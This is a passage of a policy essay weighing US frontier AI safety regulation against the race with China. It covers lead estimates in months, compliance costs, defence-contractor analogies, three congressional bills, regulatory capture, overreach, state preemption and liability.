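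The scores probably exaggerate how far the gap closed, because models that answer nearly every question correctly get similar scores even if one is still much better at harder work. Measuring the gap in months avoids this problem. By that measure, the best Chinese models that anyone can download were still months behind nearly two years after Abiri's figures end. The lead has stayed short but has not disappeared. A short lead makes speed less valuable because the advantage is small, but it also strengthens the race argument because a month's delay uses up a larger share of the lead.

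Whether Abiri's third assumption holds depends on the kind of threat. Being first gives limited protection against near-term dangers such as AI-assisted hacking and disinformation, or later against AI help with biological weapons, because attackers can use any capable model that is available. Abiri argues that removing oversight spreads these dangers to everyone, including the leading country. This is convincing for openly released models but less so for a model that a company keeps private, which a government might use to find and fix weaknesses before its rivals could exploit them. But the government would need to know what the model can do, and a company without oversight might not tell it.

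### What safety rules have cost so far

Critics of regulation usually assert that it is burdensome, and its defenders often answer with comparisons from other industries. Abiri cites Britain's financial regulator, which set up a "sandbox" where companies could test new products under supervision and authorised those companies 40 percent faster than under its usual process. That is a good argument for well-designed supervision over clumsy supervision, but it can't show that supervision imposes no burden, because the comparison has no unregulated group.

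After a 1992 law created shared deadlines for American drug approval and had drug companies pay fees towards the cost of reviewers, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. Regulators with funding and deadlines can evidently work much faster, but ten months is still longer than the whole American lead in AI on most current estimates. Abiri also concedes that the Dodd–Frank financial reforms cost American banks more than $50 billion a year and fell hardest on small ones.

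The AI safety laws passed so far are much lighter than either. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law reserves its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million, which addresses the Dodd–Frank complaint about small firms. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties with a 72-hour reporting deadline. Neither law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

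Measurements of what these laws cost developers are hard to find, and New York's law is too new to have any. As a rough calculation, 50 full-time compliance staff at $500,000 each would cost a developer $25 million a year, about a quarter of what ITIF says the computing alone cost for a 2023 model like GPT-4. The number of staff is a guess, but it would have to be far too low for compliance costs to change a company's place in a race.

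The leading AI developers were publishing safety frameworks before any law required it, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* sees an emerging consensus around the practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also signed the EU's code of practice, which is more demanding than California's SB 53, and they kept releasing frontier models throughout 2026. Perhaps they would have released them sooner without the rules, but no company has publicly identified a model that SB 53 delayed.

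Some rules delay products. Apple withheld its new AI features from iPhones in the EU until 2025, blaming the bloc's competition law for digital platforms. That delay affected Europeans' phones, not Apple's research. Abiri's clearest example of a safety rule delaying a model is Baidu's Ernie Bot, but later Chinese models were approved within weeks, once companies knew what documents the regulator wanted. Most of the delay from a new approval system probably falls on the first companies to apply.

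### What a month's delay would do to the lead

To compare different ways of losing time, this section assumes an American lead of three to seven months, based on two late-2026 estimates. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published in December by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, put the best downloadable model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Both estimates leave out unreleased models, so the lead inside the laboratories could be larger or smaller.

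If a regulator holds each finished model for a month of testing while the developer works on the next one, the developer's lead in released models shrinks by up to a month. It shrinks no further, because every release is delayed by the same amount, and the developer's lead in research does not change. The actual loss could be smaller, because some Chinese developers train their models on the answers of American ones, and a later American release would also delay their access to those answers.

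**A one-month delay to all development** also stops research and training. If the rival keeps going, the real lead falls by a month, from three months to two or from seven to six. If a rule caused a one-month delay every year and the rival never slowed, a three-month lead would be gone in three years.

Moonshot estimates that losing overseas computing power would stretch its usual six months between major releases to a year. If that is right and each release brings the same improvement, the overseas chips double the rival's speed, and a year of access to them is worth six months of progress. The estimate is shaky, but even if only a quarter of the effect is real, a year of access is still worth a month and a half.

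| Event | Months of lead lost | Share of a three-month lead | Share of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each release delayed by a month | 0 to 1 | up to 33% | up to 14% |
| All development delayed by a month, once | 1 | 33% | 14% |
| Rival has rented chips for a year, a quarter of Moonshot's estimate | 1.5 | 50% | 21% |
| Rival has rented chips for a year, Moonshot's full estimate | 6 | 200% | 86% |

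On these assumptions, a year of lawful chip rentals weakens the US position in the AI race more than a month's halt to all US AI development would, and much more than a month of testing before release. The comparison is rough, but Moonshot's actual slowdown would have to be less than about a sixth of the estimate to reverse the ranking.

The companies that warn about delay are mostly not the ones that supply the chips, so this is not simply hypocrisy. But anyone who thinks a month of testing would endanger the country should be far more alarmed by remote access, and should have wanted BIS to adopt its November rule years earlier.

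The dominance doctrine calls for a different calculation. Suppose AI has made the leader's research three times as fast, while the rival still works at ordinary speed and is three ordinary months behind. If the leader pauses for a month, its lead falls to two months. Without the pause the lead would have grown to five, so the leader loses three months of ordinary progress, rather than the one it would lose without the speedup. But after resuming, it gains two ordinary months on the rival every month and recovers its old lead in about two weeks. The danger is that the rival's own research speeds up during the pause, which is a good reason to know how far along the rival is before pausing, and not to give it chips.

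### If AI is strategic

Companies that call AI a strategic asset are usually asking the government to leave them alone. But a company that calls its technology strategic in Ding and Dafoe's sense is saying that its own decisions will not give the nation what it needs, which is a reason for the government to intervene.

What the state should do depends on the externality. If the main one is that developers capture few of the benefits AI brings to the wider economy, the remedy might be subsidies, public research or help for businesses adopting AI. Other externalities support oversight. A developer that loses its model's weights to a foreign spy bears only part of the damage. A developer that releases a model capable of helping terrorists make a pathogen bears almost none of the damage unless a court holds it liable. And each developer that cuts testing to beat an American competitor pushes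 the others to do the same.

The government can also choose the wrong remedy, as it did with machine tools in 1986. So the definition gives a reason for state attention, but each rule still has to add more security than it takes away. Some safety rules would easily pass that test because they protect the lead directly. For example, standards for guarding model weights would make it harder for a rival to quickly steal a model that took a year to build.

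### What defence contractors accept

The United States already imposes duties on private companies whose work matters to national security. A company that wants classified contracts needs a facility clearance, which the Defense Department grants only after examining the company's ownership, management and security. Senior managers need personal clearances and must report certain foreign contacts. Contractors that handle sensitive defence information must report a cyberattack within 72 hours, and government auditors can check what they charge.

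Foreign ownership does not disqualify a company from classified American work, but it brings extra conditions. The American arm of BAE Systems, a British group, does highly classified work under an agreement that puts cleared American citizens on its board and limits what its parent can see and decide. Tyson's remark that control sometimes matters more than ownership is close to official American policy on such work.

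Frontier AI developers take on duties such as security vetting and contract audits only if they want defence work. Anthropic's clearance covered its classified business, not the models it sold to everyone else. A company could develop the most capable AI in the world without taking on any of these duties, which is odd if such a model matters as much as its makers tell Congress. Hardly anyone argues that vetting Lockheed Martin's managers or auditing its contracts gives China the lead in fighter aircraft, although newer defence companies do complain that the paperwork keeps them out.

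The comparison has limits. A defence contractor accepts its duties in return for public money, and most of what a chatbot developer does has nothing to do with weapons. Clearance rules also address spying and fraud better than they address a model that behaves dangerously. They depend on people telling the truth, so they are only as good as the checks on what people disclose. Jensen Huang testified in December that he had not disclosed his relationship with the former Megaspeed executive to the government. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a seeming violation of his security clearance.

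The duties that seem worth borrowing are the ones that don't depend on a contract: inspection by people with clearances, prompt reporting of breaches, disclosure of foreign owners and secure handling of the most sensitive material. Versions of several are already in the bills before Congress.

### Three bills in Congress

The three bills that would create a federal AI regulator differ in who does the testing and how much the government decides.

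| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, as revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy (both parties) | Sen. Schiff (Democrat) | Rep. Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators placed inside companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Main control | Government safety standards, before internal or external use | Approval before each release | No binding federal safety standards |
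| Limits on pace | Yes | No | No |

The revised FRONTIER Act would slow developers the least and rely the most on their goodwill. Its supporters have a serious argument. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, praised an earlier version in Capitol Releases, arguing that AI changes too fast for fixed rules and that a competitive market of accountable verifiers could keep up. But someone has to decide what the verifiers check. If developers choose and pay them, and no binding standard exists, a developer can shop for the most lenient one, as banks could with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crash. Verification would probably work better if verifiers answered to the regulator and could lose their licences.

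The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say in effect formalises what the Trump administration already does. In the worked example, the Act would delay releases but not research, so it would shorten the lead only slightly, provided the regulator decides within weeks. But it would not address some of the most serious dangers, which arise before release, when a company uses a new model to write its own software and run its own experiments.

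The SAFE AI Act would close that gap by testing models before internal use too. It is also the closest of the three to the defence model, since the Pentagon has long kept its own officials at major contractors' plants. Its most unusual provision would let CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests AI, limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities or limit the inputs to development, and require companies to maintain human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as letting CAISI in effect forbid fully automated AI research.

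This power could set the country back the most in a race, because it applies to development itself. It is also the only provision in the three bills that would let the country use its lead as Aschenbrenner had in mind, by slowing every American developer at once. Whether using it was wise would depend on how far behind China was at the time, so the regulator would need good intelligence about Chinese developers as well as American ones.

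The act is poorly timed because most of it would not take effect for 18 months, which is two and a half to six times as long as the lead it is supposed to protect. The Commerce Secretary could, however, issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. The White House has moved faster on one point, where its AI task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

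#### Capture

A regulator can end up serving the companies it supervises. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups urged Senate leaders to let the government, not AI companies, set binding standards and to require independent audits. They argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose. Nvidia's public silence about its doubts over Megaspeed lends some support to this argument.

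Government evaluators would not depend on developers for their pay, but they could still be captured by the prospect of a job at a developer, where the few people able to test frontier models could earn far more. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a pre-release testing requirement constrains developers only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. It suggests that, with roughly five frontier developers to cover, government testing might be both faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. Fees on developers could pay for the testing, as they do in drug approval, provided that the fees did not depend on the results.

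#### Overreach

The opposite danger is that a government uses safety powers for other purposes. Judge Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for public criticism, though the appeals court disagreed about the motive. A Commerce Secretary who could block any release would have a lot of influence over what developers said, whom they hired and which administration they praised. The department also holds shares in Intel, so it would be regulating companies that buy chips from Intel or its competitors.

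Better drafting can reduce this risk. The law could require a regulator to publish its standards in advance, give written reasons for blocking a model, decide by a fixed date and defend its decision quickly in court. China's order to undo the Manus sale is an example of what to avoid. The SAFE AI Act relies on written standards, which is better than a power to approve models without them, if the standards are specific enough for a court to apply.

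State law is another check, and federal bills have changed considerably in how they treat it over a few months. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the Great American AI Act, a draft that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte circulated in June, would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it overrode state law so broadly that it would do more harm than good as written. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan then introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July, with uniform national standards to prevent a patchwork of state rules. Trahan's revision no longer overrides stronger state laws,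 and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of it.

Leaving states free to regulate protects against a weak or politicised federal regulator, but it also means a single legislature could impose a delay that Congress had decided against. This drawback is small while state laws require only plans and reports. If a large state began to require its own approval before release, the companies' complaint about a patchwork of state laws would become much stronger.

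Liability rules require no licence and give officials no veto. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so they would have to weigh harms they can now mostly ignore. This directly addresses the externality in Ding and Dafoe's theory and leaves the pace of work to the company. However, a court can act only after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe whose damages exceed its assets.
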